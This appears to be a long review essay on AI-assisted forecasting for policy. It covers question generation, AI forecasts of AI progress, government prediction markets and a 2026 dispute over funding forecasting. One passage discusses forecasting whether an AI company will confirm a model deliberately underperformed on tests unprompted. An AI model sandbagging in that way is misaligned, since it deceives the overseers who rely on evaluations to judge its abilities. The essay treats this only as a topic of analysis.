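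Freeciv differs from the real world in two ways that seem especially important. Its computer players follow fixed rules, while companies look for ways around a new tax and voters may punish the party that introduced it. Lee and colleagues warn that skill may not transfer to worlds with adaptive opponents. But language models have read thousands of studies of real taxes, which might help them as the manual helped GPT-5.6 Sol. I therefore expect results from the game to understate how well models can forecast the effects of familiar policies, and to be a better guide for unprecedented ones, such as a pause in AI training.

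### Finding the right questions

Forecasting contests start with a list of questions, but choosing the questions is often a large part of a policymaker's problem. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tests a way to find informative questions. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that would change this probability a lot. Linked together, these events form a tree whose branches show how the person's view would change. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions.

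Eight superforecasters then rated the questions by value of information, which measures how much a person expects the answer to change their mind. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction at 1%, and would raise this to 5% if a certain event happened and lower it to about 0.56% if it didn't. If the event has a 10% chance of happening, the average change is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.44, or about 0.8 percentage points. An event that would raise the risk to 50% but has only a 0.1% chance of happening produces an average change of about 0.1 points, because it will almost certainly not happen.

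McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 questions from their interviews with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 had a higher value of information than any of the popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). One of the best was whether, by 2030, AI systems would do something like freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. The popular questions included whether a computer would pass a particular version of the Turing test.

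This is decent evidence that popular questions are a poor guide to what matters, but platforms don't choose questions for their value of information, so their questions are fairly easy to beat on that measure. The ratings are also people's guesses about how they would change their minds, and nobody can check those guesses until the questions resolve. A question can also be informative without being useful. The highest-rated one asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual, and by the time that resolved yes, it would be very late as a warning.

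The method also took a lot of work, with more than 20 interviews and many rounds of forecasts. McCaslin and colleagues suggested that language models could do some of it. A researcher at FutureSearch tried something similar in 2026, starting from 12 broad questions about AI strategy, such as whether AI would lead to an extreme concentration of power. Software split them into narrower questions and then into precise ones that forecasters could answer. The researcher picked the best three for each broad question, 36 in all, and had Claude Opus divide each into ten research questions. For five of these sets of ten, AI agents did the research and produced a forecast.

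Some of the results were good. One question was whether a Western AI company would confirm by the end of 2027 that a model had deliberately underperformed on a test unprompted. The follow-up questions divided the problem sensibly, and included whether training could produce the goal of underperforming as well as the ability.

The weaknesses were mostly in the details. The software often asked about outdated models or tests that AI had already mastered, and set deadlines too early for the answers to be interesting. It added pointless restrictions, such as requiring a result to come from a major AI company. On the question about underperforming, the forecast relied too heavily on the absence of known cases in about 3,000 transcripts, and too little on how models might change. The researcher gave the system 9 out of 10 for finding important questions, but 6.5 for turning them into forecastable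 ones and 6.5 for the forecasts. These scores are one person's rough impressions of hand-picked results, and the researcher's company sells the software, so they show only that the idea is promising.

Professional question writers have been less impressed. In *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions*, Adler (2025) found that leading models struggled to write solid forecasting questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues showed that newer systems can produce large numbers of questions that resolve cleanly, but they designed theirs to test forecasters, not to inform policy. Good Judgment now uses AI to help generate questions, but always keeps people involved in client work.

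Even a good set of questions may leave out the best option. A forecaster could compare a carbon tax with a ban on petrol cars and correctly favour the tax, when cheaper electricity would have cut emissions more than either. Current forecasting systems mostly assess the options they are given, so someone else has to propose those options.

### Getting reasons as well as a number

People often complain that a bare probability gives the reader no reasoning to question. A minister told only that a policy has a 30% chance of working can't tell which part to fix or whether the forecaster has overlooked something. Forecasting contests discourage explanations, because they reward only accuracy and a careful explanation can help rivals.

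AI systems can write an explanation for every forecast at little extra cost. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an earlier post by Alexander, describes a FutureSearch forecast about 2040 that took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. According to the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) page, each model on the Forecasting Research Institute's risk dashboard gives a short rationale and its main sources along with its probabilities. The explanation was the most useful part of Opus 5's forecast about an AI pause, since it showed that the 62% had nothing to do with the effects of pausing.

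Conditional forecasts can also serve as explanations. *Conditional Forecasting As Model Parameterization* (Hickman, 2025) argues for using them to clarify people's vague models of the world. For example, one adviser might give a policy a 20% chance of success and another 60%, though both think it would probably work if the courts allowed it. They could then focus their debate on whether the courts would allow it.

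But an explanation may not describe how a model reached its answer. In the backtests described earlier, models' explanations almost never mentioned later events, even when knowing about those events seemed to improve the forecasts. A long list of sources can also make a forecast look more reliable than it is, and few readers will check 212 sources.

In the stricter Freeciv tests, Li, Yu and colleagues had models predict the intermediate steps as well as the final result, then checked both against the game. Between 4.7% and 9.5% of predictions did well on the final result but badly on the steps, so the models were sometimes right for the wrong reasons. The strongest model in this experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol, predicted the effects of changes best when it had to make its reasoning explicit by writing a small simulation of the game and running it 50 times.

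### How far the objection still holds

AI systems already give reasons and, with some human help, can suggest decent questions, so the objection is much weaker on those two points than it would have been two years ago. It is still strong for causal questions. No public test shows that an AI system can predict the effects of real policies as well as a good human adviser, and the best available substitute test, a computer game, suggests that models exaggerate those effects.

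However, ministers already rely on causal forecasts from human advisers, and hardly anyone scores those either. When Lee and colleagues gave ten members of the public ordinary questions about Freeciv, their combined forecasts were no better than spreading the probability evenly over all the answers. Those people were beginners, so this doesn't show how experts would do, but AI should still be compared with real advisers, who don't always know what a policy will do.

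Randomised trials would be a good way to compare AI systems with human experts on causal questions. Governments and charities sometimes choose by lottery who gets a cash payment or a new kind of teaching, and AI systems and experts could predict the results before publication. These forecasts would be easy to score, but they would cover only policies that someone is willing to randomise. That leaves out most of foreign policy and nearly everything a government might do about advanced AI.

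## Long-range questions and forecasts of AI progress

Another objection to starting with forecasting is that the most important questions are often the last to resolve. A developer who tests a system on thirty-day questions gets about twelve rounds of feedback a year, or about 120 by the time ten-year questions written today produce their first scores in December 2036. Writing new ten-year questions every month would bring monthly scores, but only from then on.

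Contests between AI systems and top human forecasters provide little evidence about long-range forecasting. ForecastBench includes questions that run for up to ten years, but Good Judgment pointed out in early 2026 that the ones resolved so far were mostly short-range. Parity on those questions is evidence of skill at forecasting the next few months, but people who want to know when advanced AI will arrive are usually asking about years or decades.

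### Forecasts made decades ago

There is little evidence on how accurate long-range forecasts are, even those made by people. The forecaster Nuño Sempere reviewed it in 2023 in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*. Tetlock wrote in *Superforecasting* that there was no evidence anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead, apart from the very obvious and a few lucky hits. In his earlier research, experts' accuracy fell towards chance by about five years out.

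A 2023 study by Tetlock and colleagues was more encouraging. It examined forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which countries' borders would change, over 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons, but not on borders. The 25-year forecasts had a Brier score of 0.07, which Sempere thinks "isn't terrible".

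A score of 0.07 is better than the 0.1 or so that the best AI systems get on questions with much shorter horizons, but the comparison is unfair because Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that rarely change. If 7.6% of the events happened, a forecaster who gave 7.6% to each would score 0.076 × 0.924 = 0.07 without knowing anything about any country. The specialists' advantage on nuclear weapons is better evidence of skill than the score.

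Sempere also gave reasons why people who are good at short-range questions might be bad at long-range ones. Forecasters who answer many short-range questions learn that things change more slowly than people think, which is a good rule for the next month but may be a bad one for the next ten years. Forecasters who follow it can also score well for a long time before it fails. Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance each year of a large catastrophe, such as a pandemic. A forecaster who correctly says 2% every January will score worse than one who says 0% until a catastrophe happens, and about 82% of decades (0.98¹⁰) won't have one.

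Long-range questions about AI can also be ambiguous. Sempere's colleague Misha Yagudin knew of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI" (artificial general intelligence), so two forecasters who gave different dates might not disagree. Prizes can also reward the wrong forecast. If AI brings unimaginable wealth, nobody will care about a small prize for having predicted it, so forecasters who want a prize they will value have a reason to predict that it won't, whatever they believe.

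### How forecasts of AI progress have done

Enough questions about AI have now resolved to check some of these worries. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts among the tournament's 169 participants. They forecast and debated catastrophic risks in four stages, and also answered some shorter questions.

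By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology and underestimated progress in AI.

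Superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Three of the questions were about scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension on long passages). Experts gave probabilities of about 21%, 25% and 44% to the results that language models later achieved, while superforecasters gave about 9%, 7% and 20%. These forecasts were poor, but they are closer to one mistake than to three, because the same general improvement in language models raised all the scores.

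The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has collected forecasts about AI every month since the summer of 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations. The median expert thought that by 2030 AI would help with 18% of American work hours and use 7% of American electricity, about four times and seven times the respective levels at the time.

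Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, joined the panel in August 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares the panel's forecasts and several others with what happened. The table gives the main examples. FrontierMath tests very hard mathematics, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming. Task length is how long a task takes a skilled person, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems.

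| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
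| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue rate | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The first two rows show Todd's own mistakes, and Todd had been more optimistic about AI than most of the panel. In Todd's view, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to eighteen months.

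Forecasts about the wider economy did better. Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there haven't been any. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 might even be too high.

### The Millennium Problems

The worst misses were in mathematics. The Millennium Prize Problems are famous math problems, each with a $1 million prize. In a round of questions in August and September 2025, the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. That round included 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public (LEAP, 2025). Todd reports that an earlier survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, in December 2024, had a median date of about 2054. Todd's own forecast was only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

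Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Problem that year at 5%. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the one about the equations of fluid flow. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a computer-checked proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's AI model Claude had helped to find the proof.

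The 5% forecast has a Brier score of 0.90, which is very poor, but a single forecast proves little. It also wasn't really a new mistake, because anyone who agreed with the panel about 2040 would have given a low probability to the last few months of 2026. A constant chance of about 6% a year compounds to 60% over the fifteen years from 2025 to 2040.

The panel's 60% forecast gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16, even though hardly anyone on the panel can have expected a solution so soon. Yes-or-no questions with distant deadlines are a weak test of how fast people expect progress to be. A panel that expected the first solution in 2027 and one that expected it in 2038 could both have said 60%. To tell them apart, the organisers have to ask about several dates or for a median date.

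Small differences in wording can matter as much as the date. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI system to work independently and the solution to appear in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. The median forecast among its 17 forecasters was December 2035. Alpöge guided Claude, so that proof may not count, and journals can take years to review a long proof. The question could therefore stay open long after most people accept that AI can solve such problems.

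### Why so many forecasts were too slow

Superforecasters' habits probably explain some of this. They earned that title on questions where the status quo usually held, and they underestimated AI more than experts did, as we would expect from Sempere's argument. But superforecasters aren't always the most cautious group. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030 and the public by 2033. The institute announced probable parity five months later, so Bastani and colleagues' extrapolation to November 2026 looks more accurate so far than any of the three groups' forecasts. Samotsvety, a group of excellent short-range forecasters that includes Sempere, also expected much more from AI than the institute's superforecasters did, so people who are good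 at ordinary forecasting don't seem to share one view of AI.

Experts also underestimated the pace of progress, but for a different reason. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, and that many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports that METR's measure of task length had historically doubled about every 210 days but was doubling about every 135 days in 2025. Over a year, the historical pace multiplies task length by 3.3 and the 2025 pace by 6.5, so a careful forecaster who trusted the longer record would have been too low by about a factor of two.

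Benchmark scores are also hard to forecast. Todd had not appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Converting scores to odds makes this easier to see. FrontierMath scores rose from 40% (odds of 0.67) to 94% (odds of 15.7) in about nine months, a 23.5-fold increase in odds. The same increase from a starting score of 2% would give a score of only 32%. Someone who looks at the raw scores will therefore think progress is slow at first, then be surprised by how fast scores rise in the middle of the curve.

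Benchmarks may also exaggerate how useful AI has become. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark-based estimates with new internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The companies' tasks are messier than METR's, so some of the gap probably comes from measuring different things. Still, a superforecaster who predicted low benchmark scores because AI seemed unlikely to transform work soon may have been roughly right about work despite being wrong about the scores.

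### Whether there is an anomaly at all

Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where techniques that work elsewhere seem to fail, but some of the experts Alexander spoke to don't think there is a problem. People remember misses better than ordinary successes, and it is easy to list misses that make forecasters look either too optimistic or too pessimistic. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) starts in 1958, when Herbert Simon and Allen Newell said a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which didn't happen until 1997. The archive has categories for false and open predictions but none for correct ones, so it cannot show that forecasters are doing well. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also records successes, and by September it listed one among five settled predictions. The misses include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction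 that radiologists would become obsolete. But the site picks the public predictions that attract the most attention, and predictions of moderate progress rarely attract much.

Better samples give mixed results. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews a survey, conducted six years before ChatGPT's release, in which 352 AI researchers predicted dates for 32 milestones. It concludes that, on the broadest view, the researchers got the pace "just right". Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for five benchmarks related to AI research was mostly accurate. Half of these forecasters expected machines to match people at essentially everything by 2030, much sooner than most experts do. Their accuracy suggests that people who follow AI closely and take the trends seriously can predict its progress reasonably well.

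Some forecasts also overestimated the speed of progress. *AI 2027* is a 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own research and becomes superintelligent within about three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. But the scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It put the leading company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. Greenblatt had also seen reasonable arguments that progress in 2025 would be much faster, with AI systems completing eight-hour tasks half the time by August, but this didn't happen.

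Forecasters underestimated how quickly AI's technical abilities would improve in a 2022 tournament, a 2024 survey, a 2025 panel and the summer of 2026. Selective memory can't explain the tournament or panel results, because the organisers fixed the questions before anyone knew the answers. The pattern looks like a real bias, although the cases are related and amount to much less evidence than a list of twenty failures would suggest. It doesn't justify moving every AI forecast earlier, because someone who did so after reading Todd's list would have made their forecasts about GDP and employment worse.

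The technical forecasts may also matter less than they used to. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people who predicted AI well mostly did so by extending straight lines on graphs. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* was largely right about chatbots, AI agents and the size of the largest training runs, and mostly wrong about politics and culture. Nardo thinks that politics, the economy and culture will increasingly determine what happens with AI, and there are no comparable lines to extend for these. A government planning AI policy needs forecasts of them as well as of the technology.

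### Whether AI systems share the bias

There are good reasons to expect AI systems to underestimate AI progress too. They learn from human-written text, and their training data ends months before they make a forecast, so their picture of the latest models is out of date unless they search for newer information. Metaculus tells its bots to give the status quo extra weight. Reinforcement learning on short-term questions, most of which resolve No, could teach AI systems the same habit that Sempere worried about in people. Alexander says AI forecasters and the best human forecasters have both underestimated AI progress, including on the Millennium Problems.

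By contrast, when Metaculus asked whether a bot would reach the top 100 of a tournament, the bots correctly expected it and the Pros didn't. Neither example shows much, and there doesn't seem to be a public test that scores AI systems on a large set of questions about AI progress.

The best opportunity to test whether AI models underestimate AI progress may be the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard of automated risk forecasts. On 10 September 2026, the median forecast from its four models was that the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, would be 176 in March 2027. One forecast isn't enough to identify a bias, but new ones every few months, with many more indicators, could show fairly quickly whether the models' forecasts are consistently too low.

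The dashboard's long-range forecasts are much harder to judge. The models give a 6% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, and 12.3% by 2100. LEAP's experts gave 2% and 5% on a similar question in May and June. The models' estimates are higher, which is not what we would expect if they were strongly biased toward the status quo. But their estimates for 2050 also range from 1.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra, and a decision-maker would have to wait 24 years to see which was right or find another way to choose between them.

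### Getting scores sooner

Finnveden's 2024 essay for Forethought suggests training highly capable models only on old data. A model trained on nothing written after 2010 could forecast 2020, and researchers could score its forecasts immediately. They would probably have to train it from scratch, because telling a modern model to ignore what it knows doesn't work, and they would have to keep out newer information added to old pages by later edits.

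Such a model would allow thousands of ten-year forecasts, but they would all be about the same ten years. The pandemic alone would affect the answers to a large share of questions about travel, health, employment and public debt in 2020. Only seven full, non-overlapping decades have passed since 1950, and the earlier ones left much less text to train on. A method that worked in several of these decades would deserve some trust, but it might still fail in a decade when AI does most of the research.

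Short-term indicators require fewer resources. Two people who disagree about what AI will do by 2100 can look for events by 2030 on which their predictions also differ. The conditional trees described earlier use this idea, and so does a pilot survey in which METR (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how various test results would change their expectations about AI speeding up its own development. If a system later did well on one of these tests, policymakers would already know how much each group had said that result would change its expectations.

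People's beliefs about the distant future may depend very little on what happens soon. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. They looked for the questions resolving by 2030 that would change their minds the most. One of the best they found was expected to narrow the roughly 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. Both sides could be honest about the evidence and still disagree almost as much in 2030 as they do now. Indicators that resolve quickly also tend to be technical, such as benchmark scores, which are a poor guide to whether institutions will cope with AI.

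Researchers can check whether a system's probabilities are consistent with each other without waiting for outcomes. A catastrophe can't be less likely by 2050 than by 2030, and an AI-caused catastrophe can't be more likely than a catastrophe from any cause. The dashboard's models pass both checks. They give 0.47% to an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030, 6% to one by 2050, and 8.5% to a catastrophe from any cause by 2050. But they would also pass if all these numbers were ten times smaller. The strong link between consistency and accuracy mentioned in the last section came from ordinary questions, and nobody knows whether it holds over decades. As de Neufville remarks, AI forecasters can now make probabilities add up to 100%, so simple checks will catch fewer of the mistakes that matter.

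Consistency over time is a more demanding check. If a forecaster is using all the evidence, nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next revision. Todd (2025) found that every group of experts had shortened its estimates for artificial general intelligence in recent years. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, later moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. (An AI company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.) A long series of revisions in one direction would suggest a bias years before the questions resolved. But a few such revisions may simply reflect surprising news, and someone watching for a rare disaster should lower their estimate a little every year that it doesn't happen. Researchers would need many separate series of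 forecasts to tell bias from justified revisions, and AI systems could supply these more easily than people. LEAP has started to make this check possible for its human forecasters too. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports its first repeat of a question from its initial round.

Organisers can also score people on how well they predict another group's answer. If, next month, a panel of experts will give its own estimate of the risk by 2100, forecasters can predict that estimate now and get a score in weeks. Sempere mentions a version of this, in which people predict what another group will say in a year, and warns that it adds layers of indirection. The results are easy to misread. One of LEAP's early questions took this form, and the Forecasting Research Institute initially reported the answers as if they were ordinary probabilities.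 It corrected its report after commenters under its *Introducing LEAP* pointed this out. Forecasters who predict that 23% of a panel will describe AI progress as "rapid" may themselves be certain that it won't be, so their answer can't be read as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

This kind of scoring also rewards people for copying the other group's mistakes. Someone who had followed the mathematics closely might have thought, in the summer of 2026, that AI had a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. If the organisers were scoring them on predicting the superforecasters' answer, they would have scored best by answering 5%, as the superforecasters did.

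## Whether decision-makers use forecasts

Accurate forecasts have no effect if nobody acts on them. In the earlier example of a government deciding whether to build a safeguard, following the forecasts only one time in four cut their value by three quarters. Some critics think governments and companies use forecasts much less often than that, in which case making forecasts cheaper or more accurate would do little good. AI forecasting systems are too new for there to be much evidence of whether decision-makers use them. But governments have had access to good forecasts from crowds of people since about 2010, so we can look at how they used those.

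### Government forecasting programmes

In 2010 the American intelligence agencies opened a prediction market on their classified network. Participants traded in points instead of money, and the price of each contract served as a probability. About 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts. For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022), Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew about this market or the tournament that Tetlock's Good Judgment Project won. One of them estimated that finished intelligence reports had only ever cited the market 10 to 20 times.

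The agencies never found an office that would run the market permanently. The National Intelligence Council took it on, then handed it back to IARPA, which had helped launch it. IARPA's leaders decided their job was to develop new methods, not to operate finished ones, and the funding ran out in 2020. The Good Judgment Project's method was more accurate than the market, and it was easier to use because people simply stated their probabilities. The project's training course reached some analysts, but none of the 25 interviewees knew of an attempt to put its forecasts into a finished report.

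Samotin and colleagues say the market was also more accurate than traditional intelligence reports. Mandel recommends some scepticism about this in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*. One reason is that the reports mostly used words rather than numbers, so the researchers had to ask other analysts what probabilities the words implied. If those analysts misunderstood a report, it could be judged inaccurate when its author was right.

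A separate, public platform for American policy questions began as Foretell at Georgetown University, became INFER at the University of Maryland and moved to RAND in 2024. *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024) reports that the platform's users included RAND teams studying Russian disinformation before Germany's 2025 elections and China's efforts to build its own chip-making machines, and a government client interested in security hotspots. Most of the benefits it describes had not yet occurred. One researcher expected the forecasts to "help inform proposed policy actions", but the overview doesn't identify a policy that changed.

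In May 2025, RAND still wanted the RAND Forecasting Initiative to become the world's leading crowd forecasting programme on policy questions (RAND, 2025). That December, Dictus (2025) taught the method to an international audience in *Crowdsourced forecasting in support of government foresight*. The programme has since ended. According to its archive, 3,433 people had made 200,901 forecasts on 409 questions. RAND gives no reason there for the closure, so it shouldn't be taken as evidence of what officials thought of the programme. RAND is still interested in the subject, and in May 2026 it published *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, by Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, about fitting forecasting into the methods intelligence analysts already use.

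Britain's equivalent is Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting tournament the government launched in April 2020 to improve its intelligence analysis. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) describes civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies forecasting whether China would invade Taiwan by a certain date, or how far Covid rates would fall. Around 200 people took part regularly, using only public information. The programme later shared a set of questions with INFER on biofuels, AI and the future of the internet, and those questions closed in January 2024 (*INFER x Cosmic Bazaar Collaboration*). There doesn't seem to be a public count of how often British intelligence reports cited Cosmic Bazaar's forecasts.

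### Why analysts ignored the American market

Samotin and colleagues asked interviewees how a new crowd forecasting programme could become permanent, then sorted the answers by the obstacle each implied. An answer could count towards more than one obstacle.

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Analysts had no professional reason to use the forecasts, or no office was responsible for them | 60% |
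| Decision-makers weren't interested in numerical probabilities | 56% |
| People didn't know how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| The platforms took too much time or effort to use | 8% |
| People didn't trust a method they couldn't follow | 8% |

Some analysts had reasons to avoid the market. It gave a junior analyst's opinion as much weight as a senior one's, and a record of numerical forecasts might have shown how often mid-level officials were wrong. Others thought it was a waste of time. One interviewee said they hadn't used forecasting platforms as an analyst because they took the participants for bored colleagues "who did not have an actual job".

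Another interviewee said that most important foreign policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. That is surely true of many choices, but the difference matters when the threshold for acting lies between those two numbers. In the safeguard example, building makes sense above one in three, so a change from 20% to 40% would change the decision. The people running a market usually don't know the threshold for a particular decision, so they can't tell an official whether a change in the price is important.

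Only two interviewees raised distrust of the method, but that count probably understates the problem, which matters for AI systems because few officials will understand them. When Samotin and colleagues asked what should accompany a forecast in an intelligence report, most of the answers were about the method, and others were about who the forecasters were or what evidence they had. One person whose answer was counted as lack of interest also said that readers struggled to interpret a probability without the logic behind it.

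The most popular remedy was a senior "champion" who would ask to see the forecasts. One interviewee thought that putting a few forecasts in the president's daily intelligence briefing would quickly make other offices want them too. Sixty percent also supported requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them, though others feared that analysts would treat this as a formality. *Collaborative Intelligence*, from the Federation of American Scientists, recommended that the intelligence agencies resume crowd forecasting to complement ordinary analysis, and suggested the RAND initiative as one possible developer.

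These explanations are the opinions of 25 people who already knew about the platforms, and they could be wrong. But hardly any of the 25 blamed the technology. If they are right, an AI system with the same accuracy and no champion would have had much the same outcome.

### The 2026 funding dispute

Much of the philanthropic money for forecasting has come from effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. In spring 2026, a former number one forecaster on the platform Manifold argued in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* that the movement had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting with no tangible results.

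The essay compares forecasting to cryptocurrency, where enthusiasts start with a tool they like and then look for problems it might solve. The author couldn't find a case in which a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision, while other causes have concrete results, such as hens out of cages or about 200,000 lives saved by malaria charities. Prediction markets now trade about $500 billion a year, but a lot of that is betting on sports and short-term cryptocurrency prices. If forecasts were so useful, the author would expect donors to pay teams of forecasters to answer important questions, but most of the money has gone to platforms and tools. The essay argues that funding continues because forecasting is a fun game that makes people feel productive.

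The $100 million is a rough total. The author accepted a correction from someone at the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, who said it had earned most of its money from clients and had never received millions in grants. Any research would also struggle in a comparison with malaria charities, since nobody can count the lives saved by a think tank. But neither point affects the author's main complaint, which is that after this much spending, one would hope to find at least a few good public examples.

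The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute offered several in reply, after disclosing the obvious conflict of interest:

- The institute's work had informed AI companies' scaling policies, which set out the safeguards a company will adopt as its models become more capable.
- ForecastBench, which showed that AI might soon catch up with top human forecasters, had attracted interest from senior American national security officials.
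- The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had partly inspired a grant programme for better AI benchmarks at Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy.

The institute can't publish most of the details of the first two. The grant programme is easier to check, because Coefficient Giving cites the tournament in its public announcement. Participants had expected AI to master most existing benchmarks within a few years, and progress on those benchmarks had little bearing on their disagreements about AI's effects. Both findings suggested that the field needed better tests. The forecasts didn't have to be very accurate to be useful here, and participants did badly underestimate several benchmark scores. However, Coefficient Giving was already funding forecasting research, so this is little evidence of whether a sceptical ministry would listen to forecasts.

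The chief executive also conceded that forecasting research had fallen far short of its hoped-for impact, that typical experts and superforecasters had been underwhelming at forecasting AI progress, and that it was uncertain whether the field would have enough impact in future. In the reply, the chief executive suggested comparing the institute with public research organisations such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are spread over many readers and hard to measure.

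Other people in the discussion gave examples. The Swift Centre was advising a British minister's team on a central policy. One commenter thought that forecasts about the difficulty of growing meat from cells had probably redirected millions of dollars to better uses, such as campaigns against caging hens. Another doubted that those forecasts had moved people in the right direction. Their disagreement is useful because it separates whether a forecast changed a decision from whether it improved the decision, which people often confuse.

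### What private evidence can support

In a later exchange under *Forecasting is Way Overrated*, a critic complained that saying a forecast "informed" a policy doesn't show whether the effect was good or bad. The chief executive replied that the institute had shown its funders detailed case studies and asked them to judge their value.

The institute's case studies are better than no evidence. The funders can ask awkward questions about them, and would presumably be annoyed to learn later that one was exaggerated. But the institute chooses which cases to show, and the funders may want to believe that their earlier grants worked. It is also hard for anyone, even the official who made the decision, to know what would have happened without the forecast.

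Outsiders can learn whether a forecasting organisation's private influence was real even if the details stay secret. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an organisation would report important private influence 90% of the time if it had any, and 60% of the time if it didn't, because its staff had mistaken polite interest for influence. A reader who started at 50% should then move only to 60% after seeing such a report. An independent reviewer could provide much stronger evidence by interviewing the decision-makers in confidence and publishing only a verdict. If the reviewer confirmed 80% of real cases and 10% of imaginary ones, a positive verdict would move the reader from 60% to about 92%.

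A researcher involved with the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, similarly proposed pooling the private projects, estimating their effects and letting an outside observer look at them. The researcher was confident that organisations spending over $100 billion a year between them had some interest in forecasts, but thought the vast majority would do nothing substantive with them. If forecasts informed 1% of that spending and made it 1% more effective, the gain would be $10 million a year. If either figure were 0.1% instead, the gain would be $1 million, and nobody has good evidence for any of these percentages. The essay's author was sceptical of multiplying small numbers by very large ones. The researcher replied that the share of spending informed by forecasts could at least be measured, by tracking which teams in an organisation use them.

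### The end of the Forecasting Fund

Coefficient Giving made forecasting one of its grant areas in February 2024 (Tereick, 2024, *New Grantmaking Program*). By one commenter's count, the resulting fund gave out $15.9 million in 2025. It stopped operating on 30 March 2026.

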